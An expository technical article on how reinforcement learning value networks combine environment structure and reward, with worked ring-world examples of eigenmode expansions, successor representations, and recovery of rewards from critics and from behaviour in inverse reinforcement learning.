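# Environment Structure and Reward in What Value Networks Represent

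## What a critic learns and what it could represent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act from a numerical reward. At each step the agent is in some state s (such as its position in a maze or the current screen of a video game), takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Its policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, which is much easier with an estimate of how much future reward to expect from each state. In most modern agents, this estimate comes from a neural network called the critic, or value network.

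To predict future reward, a critic needs information about where the reward is and how the environment leads from one state to another. Its output is a single number for each state (or for each state and action), and very different internal representations can produce the same number, so the output does not reveal how the critic represents this information. A critic might contain something like a map of its environment and apply the reward to it only at the last step, or it might store how much each state is worth, with hardly any map. Real critics can fall anywhere in between, and where they fall may depend on their training.

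### Value and how a critic learns it

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected sum of future rewards when the agent starts in s and follows its policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away counts for 0.81. Q(s,a) is the same sum, except that the agent first takes action a, whatever its policy would have chosen, and then follows the policy.

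Murphy (2024) gives a small example in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field. An agent moves up and down a column of three cells. Stepping off the bottom gives a reward of 1, stepping off the top gives 0, and both end the episode. With γ = 0.9 and the optimal policy, moving down is worth 1 from the bottom cell, 0.9 from the middle cell and 0.81 from the top cell. Moving up from the middle cell is worth only 0.73, because the agent then has to come back down.

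Each of these numbers equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the state that comes next. For all states at once, this is the Bellman equation:

V = r + γPV

Here V is a list with one value per state, r lists the expected immediate reward in each state, and P is the transition matrix, which gives the probabilities of moving between states under the current policy. If the environment is small and we know P and r, we can solve for V directly using V = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix.

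An agent usually knows neither P nor r and has to learn V from experience. Monte Carlo learning waits until an episode ends, then moves the prediction for each state towards the total discounted reward that followed it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates after a single step, moving V(s) towards r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the critic's discounted prediction for the next state. Monte Carlo totals vary a lot between episodes because each adds up many chance events. TD targets vary less, but they depend on the critic's own predictions, which can make training diverge when the critic is a neural network. Many agents use a compromise that adds up several steps of real reward, then adds the discounted prediction for the state reached.

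In Murphy's example of a TD method on a column of cells, only the bottom cell's downward move has any value after the first episode. The second episode gives the middle cell a value of 0.9, and the third gives the top cell a value of 0.81. Value moves backwards along the transitions the agent has made, which is one reason to suspect that TD training leaves some trace of those transitions in the critic.

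Agents differ in how they use a critic. A deep Q-network (DQN) predicts Q(s,a) for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except for occasional random moves to explore, so its critic determines its behaviour. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an actor-critic method, in which one network or output, the actor, chooses the actions and the critic predicts only V(s). During training, PPO uses the critic's predictions to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and the actor shifts towards the better ones. Deleting the critic after training would not change the agent's behaviour. In some PPO agents the actor and critic share all their layers except the last, while in others they share none. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, call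 these coupled and decoupled architectures.

### Features and readout

A critic network ends in a simple step. Its last hidden layer produces a list of activations for the current state, the features φ(s), and the output is a weighted sum of them. If Φ is the table with one row per state and one column per feature, and w is the list of weights, then

V = Φw

The weights w are the linear readout of φ(s), so anything the critic has extracted about a state must already be in φ(s). What a critic represents therefore depends mostly on Φ.

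The equation constrains Φ very little. Lyle and Rowland (2021) point out in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* that a critic can express V exactly as long as V is a weighted combination of the columns of Φ. Φ could meet this condition with a single column equal to V, weighted by 1, or with hundreds of columns that describe the whole environment in detail.

### Features as a map

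We can make one natural guess about Φ without considering reward. An agent that wanders at random soon visits every corner of a room but may take a long time to find the door, so the walk mixes states within a room quickly and states in different rooms slowly. The eigenvectors of P describe this difference precisely. An eigenvector assigns a number to every state, and replacing each state's number with the average over the states the walk might enter next multiplies every number by the same constant λ, the eigenvalue.

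Suppose an agent on a row of four cells stays put half the time and otherwise tries to step left or right with equal probability, staying where it is if it hits a wall. One eigenvector of the transition matrix is (0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92), with λ about 0.85. It falls gradually from one end of the row to the other, and about 45 per cent of it remains after five steps of averaging. Another is (0.38, −0.92, 0.92, −0.38), with λ about 0.15. It flips sign between neighbours, and less than a hundredth of one per cent remains after five steps. Eigenvectors that change gradually between adjacent states are called smooth modes, and those that change sharply are called fine modes. A diffusion map uses a few smooth modes as coordinates. It places states close together if the walk mixes them quickly and far apart if it does not, even when only a wall separates them on the floor plan.

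*Proto-value Functions* (Mahadevan and Maggioni, 2007) turned the idea into a method. An agent explores, usually by a random walk, and the method builds a graph linking every pair of states that followed one another. It then computes the graph Laplacian, L = D − W, where W records the links and D counts the links at each state. The normalised Laplacian has eigenvalues 1 − λ, so its smallest eigenvalues belong to the smoothest modes of the random walk. The smoothest eigenvectors become the columns of Φ, and an ordinary learning algorithm finds w.

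The demonstration used a 100-cell grid whose 57 open cells formed two rooms joined by a doorway. Reaching the goal, in a corner of the second room, gave a reward of 100. The method built 20 features from 50 random-walk episodes totaling 3,463 steps. The second eigenvector was negative throughout one room and positive throughout the other, and the third varied within only one of the rooms. A weighted sum of the 20 features reproduced the sharp change in value at the dividing wall, where conventional features based on straight-line distance tend to fail.

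Mahadevan and Maggioni called the eigenvectors proto-value functions because they regarded them as building blocks for any value function on the same states. They argued that a state's value depends on the values of its neighbours, so value functions tend to be smooth along the graph and a few smooth eigenvectors can approximate them well. They noted that this argument is weaker when γ is low, because value then drops to near zero within a few steps of the reward. The eigenvectors are computed without the reward, so if the goal moves, the features can stay the same and only w needs to change.

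The successor representation leads to a similar result from a different starting point. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed that two states should have similar representations to the extent that similar states follow them. The representation is a matrix M whose entry M(s,s′) is the expected discounted number of future visits to s′ from s. In closed form M = (I − γP)⁻¹, the matrix that already appeared in the solution of the Bellman equation, so V = Mr. In Murphy's column, with an agent that always moves down, the row for the top cell is (1, 0.9, 0.81), because the agent visits the three cells now, one step later and two steps later. A reward of 1 for leaving the bottom cell gives the top cell a value of 0.81, as before. If the reward moves to the middle cell, the value becomes 0.9, and only r has to be relearned. As a critic, this is V =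 Φw, with M as the features and the rewards as the readout weights.

M and P have the same eigenvectors, which connects the two constructions. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) gives the formal match with proto-value functions, which holds for a uniformly random policy in a deterministic environment where every move is reversible. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers how to choose a fixed number of features that best predict the random walk's value function for a reward placed at each state in turn. Up to a constant term, the best features span the same space as the proto-value functions, which makes the proto-value functions the sensible choice when nothing is known about where the reward will be.

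Mahadevan and Maggioni computed their features before any value learning. A deep agent trains Φ and w together on its task's reward, so its features may not resemble a map of the environment.

### Features for one reward

When a deep agent is trained on a single task, its training data contain only one reward location, so it could drop every distinction between states that makes no difference to value. Garcin and colleagues describe the limiting case, a critic that predicts value perfectly with the fewest possible distinct internal codes. It has one code for each value that occurs, so all states with the same value share a code.

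Their example is an assembly-line inspector who accepts or rejects parts one at a time, earns more for correct decisions than for mistakes, and ends the episode by accepting a defective part. Under the best policy, the value of a state depends only on how many parts remain, so the fully compressed critic keeps something like a countdown. It discards whether the current part is defective, which is the one fact the inspector needs in order to act, so no good policy could rely on this critic's features alone. In a maze, two cells in opposite corners would have the same representation if they were equally far from the goal.

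Even the compressed critic keeps some information about transitions. Because of the Bellman equation, the value of one state constrains the value of the next, and Garcin and colleagues show that consecutive codes in this critic are strongly related. But the remaining information only concerns progress towards or away from reward, so one could not reconstruct the floor plan from it.

There is also reason to doubt that training would ever produce a feature column that fits only the final value function, V. Lyle and Rowland observe that a critic learning from its own predictions passes through a long series of interim value functions before reaching V, and its features should be able to express those too, so such a column would be poorly suited to learning.

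People have designed representations that reflect both environment structure and reward. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado, 2025) studies the default representation, a relative of the successor representation that weights each path between two states by the reward along it. In grid worlds where most steps gave a reward of -1 and certain tiles gave -20, the leading eigenvectors of the successor representation reflected only how near states were to one another. Those of the default representation also reflected where the low-reward tiles were. When every step gives the same reward, the two representations have identical eigenvectors.

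### Moving the reward and moving the walls

Telling these possibilities apart requires a definition of each kind of content that does not depend on what the features look like. We can define each kind by which change to the task would alter it. Reward content is information in the features about where reward is, and it would change if the reward moved while the dynamics (which action leads where) stayed the same. Environment content, or topology, is information about which states lead to which, regardless of where the reward is. It would change if a wall moved and the reward stayed in place.

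Moving the reward is a sharper test than moving the walls. Features that form a pure map change when the walls move but not when the reward moves. A feature that equals V changes in both cases, because V depends on the walls and the reward. Either comparison needs a baseline, since two critics that start from different random weights will differ somewhat even on identical tasks.

Psychologists used the same pair of interventions on rats long before anyone trained a critic. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated versions of Edward Tolman's maze experiments. In one, an agent explored a maze at random and then learned, by being placed repeatedly at a single spot, that this spot now held a reward. An agent with a stored successor matrix M took the shortest path there on its first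 attempt, while a simpler TD agent that stored only values learned nothing about the route. In the other experiment, a barrier blocked the usual path to the reward, and the agents encountered it only by starting right beside it. This time the successor agent also failed. It had corrected the row of M for the state next to the barrier, but the rows for states further back still predicted a clear passage, so it walked towards the barrier. Its features represented the environment as it was before the barrier was added.

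The policy complicates the division between environment and reward. P depends on the policy as well as the walls, because each entry averages over the actions the agent tends to take. Russek and colleagues illustrate this with two successor representations of the same position in the same maze, which predict different visits because one agent moves at random and the other prefers to go right. Training moves the policy towards reward, so reward can affect the features even when they encode only transitions. In Murphy's column, an agent that has learned to go down has the row (1, 0.9, 0.81) for the top cell. If the top exit were rewarded instead, the agent would learn to leave at once and the row would be (1, 0, 0). The features therefore depend on which exit is rewarded, even though the walls are the same. To isolate the direct effect of reward on the features, a test has to hold the policy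 fixed while the reward moves. If the agent is free to adapt, the test also measures the effect of reward through behaviour.

These distinctions matter when trying to learn an agent's goals by looking inside its critic. For example, an interpreter might find a feature that is strongly active throughout the far room of a maze. If the critic's features are specific to its reward, this is fair evidence that something in that room gives reward. If they form a map of the maze, the feature resembles the second eigenvector of a random walk in any two-room maze, wherever the reward is and even if there is none. The information about the goal is then in the readout weights. If the feature comes from the policy, it shows where the agent tends to go, which indicates where the reward is only to the extent that the agent has learned to find it.

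## How a value function combines environment and reward

In an environment with only a few states, we can calculate the value function exactly, without training a network. For a fixed policy, the value function is a matrix built from the transitions, multiplied by the list of rewards. How much the value function reflects the environment's structure depends heavily on the reward.

### From the Bellman equation to a sum over modes

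The Bellman equation, V = r + γPV, has V on both sides. If we replace the V on the right with the whole right-hand side, we get V = r + γPr + γ²P²V. Repeating the substitution without end gives

V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + γ³P³r + …

Here Pr lists the expected reward one step after each state, P²r lists the expected reward two steps after, and so on. The series converges because γ is below 1. Multiplying it by (I − γP) leaves only r, so the series equals (I − γP)⁻¹r, the formula from the previous section.

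The powers of P are awkward to calculate in general but easy for an eigenvector, which P only multiplies by its eigenvalue λ. Suppose P is symmetric, so that a step from s to s′ is always as likely as a step from s′ to s. P then has one eigenvector u per state, and these eigenvectors are at right angles to one another. Scaled to length 1, they can express any list of rewards as r = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + …, where the component cₖ is the dot product of r with uₖ. In the series for V, the mode uₖ picks up the factor 1 + γλₖ + γ²λₖ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − γλₖ). Therefore

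V = Σₖ cₖ · 1/(1 − γλₖ) · uₖ

Petrik (2007), in *An Analysis of Laplacian Methods for Value Function Approximation in MDPs*, derived this expansion to explain why Mahadevan and Maggioni's proto-value functions worked so well. The modes and eigenvalues come from the transitions, and the reward enters only through the components cₖ. Each cₖ is multiplied by the gain of its mode, 1/(1 − γλₖ), to give that mode's component in the value function. The gain falls from 1/(1 − γ) at λₖ = 1 to 1/(1 + γ) at λₖ = −1.

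Smoother modes have higher gain. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) defines the variation of a function as the sum over all states of the gap between its value at a state and its expected value one step later. For an eigenvector, the gap at each state is (1 − λ) times the eigenvector's entry there. A mode with λ = 1 is constant, and a mode with λ = −1 reverses its sign, on average, at every step. The value function is therefore a smoothed version of the reward, with smoothness defined by the transitions.

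### A ring of eight states

Suppose eight states form a ring and an agent steps clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability forever. The eigenvectors of the transition matrix P are waves that fit a whole number of times around the ring. Waves that fit once, twice or three times come in pairs that differ only in where their peaks fall.

| Waves around the ring | Number of modes | λ | Gain at γ = 0.9 | Gain at γ = 0.99 |
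|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.707 | 2.75 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.707 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 4 (alternating) | 1 | −1 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Put a reward of 1 at a single state, the goal, and take γ = 0.9. This reward contains all eight modes in equal strength, so the shape of V comes entirely from the gains. At the goal, the constant mode contributes 1.25, the one-wave pair 0.69, the two-wave pair 0.25, the three-wave pair 0.15 and the alternating mode 0.07, for a total of 2.41. At the state opposite the goal, the one-wave and three-wave pairs count negatively, and the total is 0.73. The values at distances 0 to 4 from the goal are

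2.41, 1.56, 1.07, 0.81, 0.73

Each value satisfies the Bellman equation. For example, the goal's value is 1 + 0.9 × 1.56. The reward is zero at seven of the eight states, but the value differs at every distance from the goal because the transitions spread the reward around the ring. An agent could reach the goal from any state by repeatedly moving to a neighboring state with a higher value.

If the states have rewards of +1 and −1 alternately, the reward is exactly the alternating mode, so V is 0.53 times the reward, or +0.53 at the rewarding states and −0.53 at the others. These values don't show that the states form a ring, because a chessboard with +1 on the white squares and −1 on the black ones, and an agent that always moves to an adjacent square, would give the same two numbers, as would a world with only two states. With a reward of 1 everywhere, the value is 10 at every state of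 the ring, as it would be in any other environment.

Between these extremes, a value function usually contains some of each kind of mode. Lyle and colleagues analysed a near-optimal value function for MountainCar, a standard test problem in which a car, whose state is its position and velocity, must build up momentum to climb a hill. Smooth modes dominated the value function, but representing its sharp discontinuity also required some weight on modes with negative eigenvalues.

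### What a longer horizon adds

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the agent care about rewards roughly ten times further into the future, and we might expect the value function to contain more of the map as a result. On this ring it hardly does. The gain of the constant mode goes from 10 to 100, while that of the one-wave modes only goes from 2.75 to 3.33. With the reward at a single goal, the values at distances 0 to 4 become

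13.79, 12.92, 12.31, 11.95, 11.83

The constant mode contributes 12.5 to each value. A random walk eventually visits all eight states equally often, so in the long run it collects 1/8 per step wherever it started, and multiplying this by a gain of 100 gives 12.5. As γ rises, the gap between the goal and the opposite state grows only from 1.68 to 1.96, and stays below 2 however close γ comes to 1. The gap shrinks from 70 per cent to 14 per cent of the goal's value. A critic with a high γ therefore has to estimate a large shared number accurately, and the information about location is in small differences between states.

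How much of the large-scale layout a longer horizon brings into the value function depends on the size of the environment. On a ring of 80 states, the one-wave modes have λ = 0.997, and their gain rises from about 9.7 to about 77 as γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99. A random walk needs far more than ten steps, the horizon at γ = 0.9, to get around such a ring, so the longer horizon brings in more of the layout. The same is true of two rooms joined by a narrow door, where the mode that separates the rooms also has an eigenvalue close to 1.

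### States the value cannot tell apart

The single-goal values on the ring represent how close each state is to the goal, but not where it is on the ring. The two states at distance 2 are on opposite sides, four steps apart, yet both have a value of 1.07. The eight states have only five distinct values, so the value alone doesn't determine whether the agent is on the left or the right.

Q-values have the same gap. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) points this out for a deterministic maze with a single rewarded goal. There, Q-values show whether an action brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which state it leads to if several are equally far from the goal.

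The ties come from the symmetry of this reward. Adding a reward of 0.5 at a state next to the goal gives all eight states on the ring different values, from 3.19 at the goal to 1.13 at the state opposite it. The values then at least distinguish the states. Letcher and colleagues prove that in finite deterministic environments, the transitions can be recovered from the Q-values for one reward function without such coincidences, whereas stochastic environments need many reward functions.

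### Features built from the reward

The series for V suggests a way to build features from the reward. Take r, Pr, P²r and so on as the columns of Φ, and the value function is a weighted sum of them. Mathematicians call the space they span a Krylov space. On the ring, with the reward at a single goal, the entries depend only on the distance to the goal:

| Feature | Distance 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
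| r | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pr | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P²r | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| P³r | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| P⁴r | 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |

Each power of P spreads the reward one state further. Every vector after P⁴r is a weighted sum of the first five. Petrik showed that the number of vectors needed never exceeds the degree of the minimal polynomial of I − γP. For a symmetric P, that degree is the number of distinct eigenvalues, which is five for the ring. The reward-driven features therefore span five dimensions and cannot distinguish left from right, but the eight eigenvectors of P, calculated without the reward, span all eight dimensions and can make that distinction.

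Five reward-driven features reproduce this value function exactly, but five of the smoothest eigenvectors do not. With fewer features, the eigenvectors can fit better. The best least-squares fit to V using only r, Pr and P²r has a total squared error of 1.83, because all three features are zero at distances 3 and 4. The three smoothest eigenvectors leave an error of 0.38, and the constant mode together with r and Pr leaves an error of 0.10.

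Petrik recommended this kind of mixture, arguing that the reward-driven vectors capture short-term behaviour and the smooth eigenvectors capture long-term behaviour. He tested the methods on two rooms of 100 cells each, joined by a one-cell doorway, with an agent that moved at random. With a smooth reward and γ = 0.99, the smooth eigenvectors were more accurate than the reward-driven features up to about ten features, and much less accurate beyond that. Computing 50 eigenvectors took 2.99 seconds, compared with 0.24 seconds for 50 reward-driven vectors.

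Petrik also built a reward orthogonal to the 190 smoothest modes. It was the easiest reward for every method except the one that adds eigenvectors from smoothest to least smooth, because that method's first 190 features contributed nothing. The remaining modes all have similar, low gains, so V is nearly proportional to r, as it is for the alternating reward on the ring. A feature basis built from the environment alone can therefore be a poor choice for a particular reward. He proposed ranking modes by the size of cₖ/(1 − γλₖ), their contribution to the value function, which requires knowing the reward. Ranking by smoothness alone gives the same order if the reward contains all modes equally.

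### Right value, wrong model

*An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection* (Parr, Li and colleagues, 2008) gives a way to locate the errors of each kind of feature. Given any fixed features Φ, we can fit one linear prediction of the immediate reward and another of the features at the next step. Together these make a small model of the environment, and Parr and colleagues proved that its value function is exactly the one that linear TD learning settles on. A critic of this form therefore has an implicit model of its environment.

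When a critic is linear in its features, its Bellman error, the difference between V and r + γPV, splits into an error in predicting the reward and an error in predicting the next features. If the features are eigenvectors of P, the second error is zero, because applying P multiplies each eigenvector by its eigenvalue λ. The critic then computes the correct values for the part of the true reward that its features can express. If the features are instead r, Pr, P²r and so on, the reward is itself a feature, so all of the error is in predicting the next features.

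In experiments by Parr and colleagues, the proto-value functions predicted their own next values well on a chain of 50 states, but they did badly because no small set of them could express the reward. On a version of blackjack, a basis that added them in order from smoothest to least smooth did not match the reward until it included the very last ones. Features that started from the reward reduced the error fairly quickly. Parr and colleagues considered it both a strength and a weakness that these features depend on a specific reward and policy.

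The two errors can also cancel. Parr and colleagues mention the case of a single feature equal to the value function, which has no Bellman error even though both parts of its model are wrong. On the ring, the best prediction of the reward from this feature is 0.39 at the goal and 0.12 at the opposite state, where the true rewards are 1 and 0. The predicted value of the feature one step after leaving the goal is 2.24, but the true figure is 1.56. The value computed at the goal is still correct, since 0.39 + 0.9 × 2.24 is 2.41.

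Reward-driven features can fail to represent the new value function when the goal moves. If the goal on the ring moves one state clockwise and the agent keeps walking at random, the new goal has a value of 2.41, and its mirror image on the other side of the old goal has a value of 1.07. The five old features have the same entries at both states, so any readout weights give the two states the same value, and the best fit is 1.74 for both. The eight eigenvectors fit the new value function exactly with new weights.

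### When the agent improves its policy

In all of these calculations, the agent walked at random. For a fixed policy, V is linear in the reward, so the values for two separate goals add up. A learning agent changes its policy in response to the reward, which also changes P, the modes and the gains.

Let the agent on the ring now step towards the goal with probability 0.75 and away from it with probability 0.25. At the goal and at the opposite state, it goes either way with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, the values at distances 0 to 4 rise to 3.96, 3.29, 2.75, 2.32 and 2.09. Part of the increase comes from the constant mode. P is no longer symmetric, and the weight of the constant mode is now the long-run average reward per step, which has risen from 0.125 to 0.34 because the agent spends about a third of its time at the goal.

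The modes have changed shape too. Under the random walk, one of the one-wave modes is positive on the left side of the goal, negative on the right, and zero at the goal and opposite it. Its entries on the left side at distances 1, 2 and 3 are in the symmetric proportion 0.71, 1, 0.71. Under the policy that favours the goal, they are 0.41, 1 and 1.22. If the reward moved to the opposite state and the agent learned to prefer that one, the order of these values would reverse. We could therefore work out which of the two states the agent favours from the modes of P, without looking at r or any readout weight.

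The eigenvector expansion fails for a policy that always steps towards the goal, because P then has only four independent eigenvectors for eight states, too few to express every reward. The series and the matrix inverse still give the right values. Parr and colleagues met this problem when they evaluated the optimal policy in a two-room maze, and they had to leave out the method that relied on a full set of eigenvectors. The proto-value functions, which come from a graph of all possible moves, also predicted their own next values less well there than on the chain.

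The policy changes repeatedly during training, so a critic has to estimate a series of different value functions. *The Value-Improvement Path* (Dabney, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines a value-improvement path as a sequence of value functions that ends at the optimal one, with each function at least as high as the one before it for every state and action. Paths with different starting points can pass through different functions, so the features that would be useful to an agent depend on where its training began.

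Lyle and Rowland measured how quickly features become less useful as the policy changes. They used a chain of 30 states with a reward of 2 for pushing against the left end and 1 for pushing against the right. They improved the policy step by step and extracted four features from each policy's successor representation. The further apart two policies were in the sequence, the worse the features of one fitted the value function of the other. The walls and rewards stayed the same, so the change in P was enough to make the features less useful.

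One way around this is to tie the features to a fixed reference policy. The default representation that Tse and colleagues study does this, and it still gives optimal values because its framework penalizes the agent for departing from the reference policy. With this penalty, an exponential of the optimal value is a linear function of the exponentials of the rewards at the terminal states, where episodes end. If only those rewards change, the features stay valid and new weights give the new optimal values, but changing the rewards at nonterminal states changes the features themselves.

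Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning*, build features that do not depend on the policy. They note that Laplacian eigenvectors, successor features and Krylov vectors all start from the transitions under one policy, so they may generalise poorly to other policies. They instead factorise the table of probabilities of reaching s′ from s by taking action a, which is the same for every policy. On the ring, moving clockwise from state 2 and anticlockwise from state 4 both lead to state 3, so these two state-action pairs get the same features. If the agent receives its reward on arriving at a state, eight such features can express Q exactly for every policy and every placement of the reward, and only the readout weights have to change.

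## Separating the reward from the environment in a value function

The Bellman equation, V = r + γPV, links the value function V, the transitions P and the reward r. If we know V and P, we can always calculate r, and if we know V and r, we can sometimes calculate P. We can calculate neither from V alone, because for any transition matrix P, the reward r = V − γPV satisfies the equation exactly. Anyone interpreting a critic from its outputs therefore needs other information about the task.

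### Recovering the reward from known transitions

Rearranging the Bellman equation gives r = (I − γP)V, so the reward in a state is the state's value minus the discounted average value of the states that can come next. In the earlier example of a ring of eight states, the reward is 1 at the goal, γ = 0.9 and the agent walks at random. The goal has a value of 2.41 and both its neighbours have a value of 1.56, so its reward is 2.41 − 0.9 × 1.56 ≈ 1. A state at distance 2 has neighbours with values of 1.56 and 0.81. Their discounted average is 1.07, which equals the state's own value, so its reward is 0. The reward is also 0 in the other states, so the calculation recovers the true reward.

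Now suppose we wrongly believe that the agent always moves clockwise. The same calculation, with only the clockwise neighbour counted, gives a different answer.

| Steps clockwise from the goal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.07 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 1.07 | 1.56 |
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovered reward | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.34 | −0.60 |

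The inferred reward is correct at the goal and opposite it, where both neighbours have the same value. Everywhere else it includes a spurious term equal to 0.45 times the difference between the anticlockwise and clockwise neighbours' values. Just past the goal, the assumed clockwise agent is walking away from the goal, so only an immediate reward can account for the state's high value. On the other side, the agent is approaching the goal, and the values are too low for an agent certain to arrive, so the calculation gives a penalty. The mistake can't be detected from the values alone, because an agent that did walk clockwise and received these rewards would have exactly this value function.

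A mistake about the policy is probably more common than one about the layout. If the agent steps towards the goal with probability 0.75, as in the preceding section, but we assume a random walk, the recovered rewards at distances 0 to 4 from the goal are 1.00, 0.27, 0.22, 0.15 and 0. States near the goal appear to be rewarded even though our map of the ring is right. They are worth more under the agent's policy than under a random walk, and the extra value shows up as reward. Assuming the wrong discount factor also distorts the recovered reward. If the reward is 1 everywhere and γ is 0.9, assuming γ = 0.99 would give a reward of 0.1.

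### Small errors in value, large errors in reward

The values so far have been exact, but a trained critic's values contain errors. Recovering the reward undoes the smoothing in the value function by multiplying each mode by 1 − γλ. At γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.1 for the constant mode and 1.9 for the alternating mode, the finest on the ring. Recovery therefore shrinks smooth errors and magnifies fine ones.

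Suppose the true reward is 1 everywhere, so the true value is 10, and the critic's estimates are alternately 0.5 too high and 0.5 too low around the ring, an error of 5 per cent. Where the critic is 0.5 too high, both neighbours are 0.5 too low, so the error in the recovered reward is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The recovered reward alternates between 1.95 and 0.05 instead of staying at 1. An error of 0.5 in the same direction at every state would change the recovered reward by only 0.05. The problem is worse at longer horizons. At γ = 0.99, the true value is 100, and an alternating error of 5 per cent causes a reward error of 9.95, about ten times the true reward.

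The critic's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the recovered reward. If V̂ is the critic's estimate, the recovered reward is V̂ − γPV̂, and its error is V̂ − (r + γPV̂), which is the Bellman error. A critic whose values are far off can still give a good reward if its errors are similar from each state to the next. Checking the Bellman error requires the reward we are trying to find, but if we know the reward in a few states, we can check the error there.

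### Working from Q-values

A critic that predicts Q(s,a) allows a more direct calculation:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

The expectation is only over what the environment does after action a. For a DQN, V(s′) is the highest Q-value in the next state, so we don't need a separate model of the policy. We can also replace the expectation with samples by taking action a in the environment and observing the next state.

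On the ring, the agent's random choices make reward estimates from V noisy. From a state next to the goal, V(s) − γV(s′) is −0.60 if the agent steps to the goal and 0.60 if it steps away, and only the average equals the true reward of 0. With Q-values, an interpreter can recover the reward from each action separately. Stepping to the goal has a Q-value of 2.17, which equals 0.9 × 2.41, and stepping away has a Q-value of 0.96, which equals 0.9 × 1.07, so the reward is 0 in both cases. The interpreter still has to average over any randomness in the environment. PPO's critic predicts only V(s), so the interpreter has to average over the agent's actions as well.

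The formula gives the expected reward for an action. If the reward also depends on the next state, the Q-values do not show which next states gave reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from an agent's behaviour, uses the same formula. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from expert demonstrations rather than a critic. They train a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into actions like the expert's, and use it to estimate how Q changes when the action changes slightly. This determines Q only up to an offset that can differ in every state. They choose the offsets by penalising large implied rewards and requiring Q to be zero where episodes end, then calculate the reward as Q(s,a) − γV(s′).

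On six maze and robot-manipulation tasks, the recovered reward's correlation with the true reward averaged 0.77 (Pearson) and 0.85 (rank). The best averages among eight other methods were 0.69 and 0.76. Leaving out the offsets made the results worse on the tasks tested. But the penalty only selects one of the many rewards that fit the demonstrations.

### What behaviour leaves undetermined

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes two simple sources of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with anything an agent does, and rescaling a reward leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged.

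The exact extent of the ambiguity depends on how we think the agent chooses its actions. A common assumption is soft optimality, in which the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), and log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), with V now including the bonus. Substituting this into the formula for the reward gives

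r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

We can learn the first term by watching the agent, but we could replace V in the other two with any function of the state. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that each choice gives a reward that produces the same policy and has the chosen function as its value function, and that no other rewards produce that policy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, traces the result to 2002 work in econometrics, where economists had been studying the same model of choice under another name.

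Behaviour therefore does not determine the value function, which a critic estimates. For a soft-optimal agent with known transitions and a known γ, the policy and an accurate critic together determine the reward. This is the reward in the critic's training signal, including any potential-based shaping, because shaping has the same form as the last two terms. It does not establish whether the agent pursues that reward.

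Without a critic, we can set V to zero, which makes log π(a|s) the reward. For the agent on the ring that favours the goal, this gives a reward of −0.29 for each step towards the goal and −1.39 for each step away. No state is special under this reward, but it explains the behaviour perfectly. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that it also gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, because changing V shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. We can therefore use this reward to compare policies, but not to find where the agent's real reward is.

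Researchers have found several kinds of extra information that pin the reward down:

- **A known reward for one action in each state.** In a classic economic study of when to replace bus engines, the cost of replacement was part of the model. Kang gives the proof. If the known action a₀ has a reward of zero, then V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(a₀|s), where s′ is the state that follows a₀. This equation has only one solution, which then gives Q and r for every action. Van der Laan and colleagues show that it is enough to fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy.
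- **Behaviour under different conditions.** Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that we can recover the reward up to a constant by watching agents pursue it with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition on the rank of a matrix that is both necessary and sufficient, and extends the analysis to approximate transition matrices.
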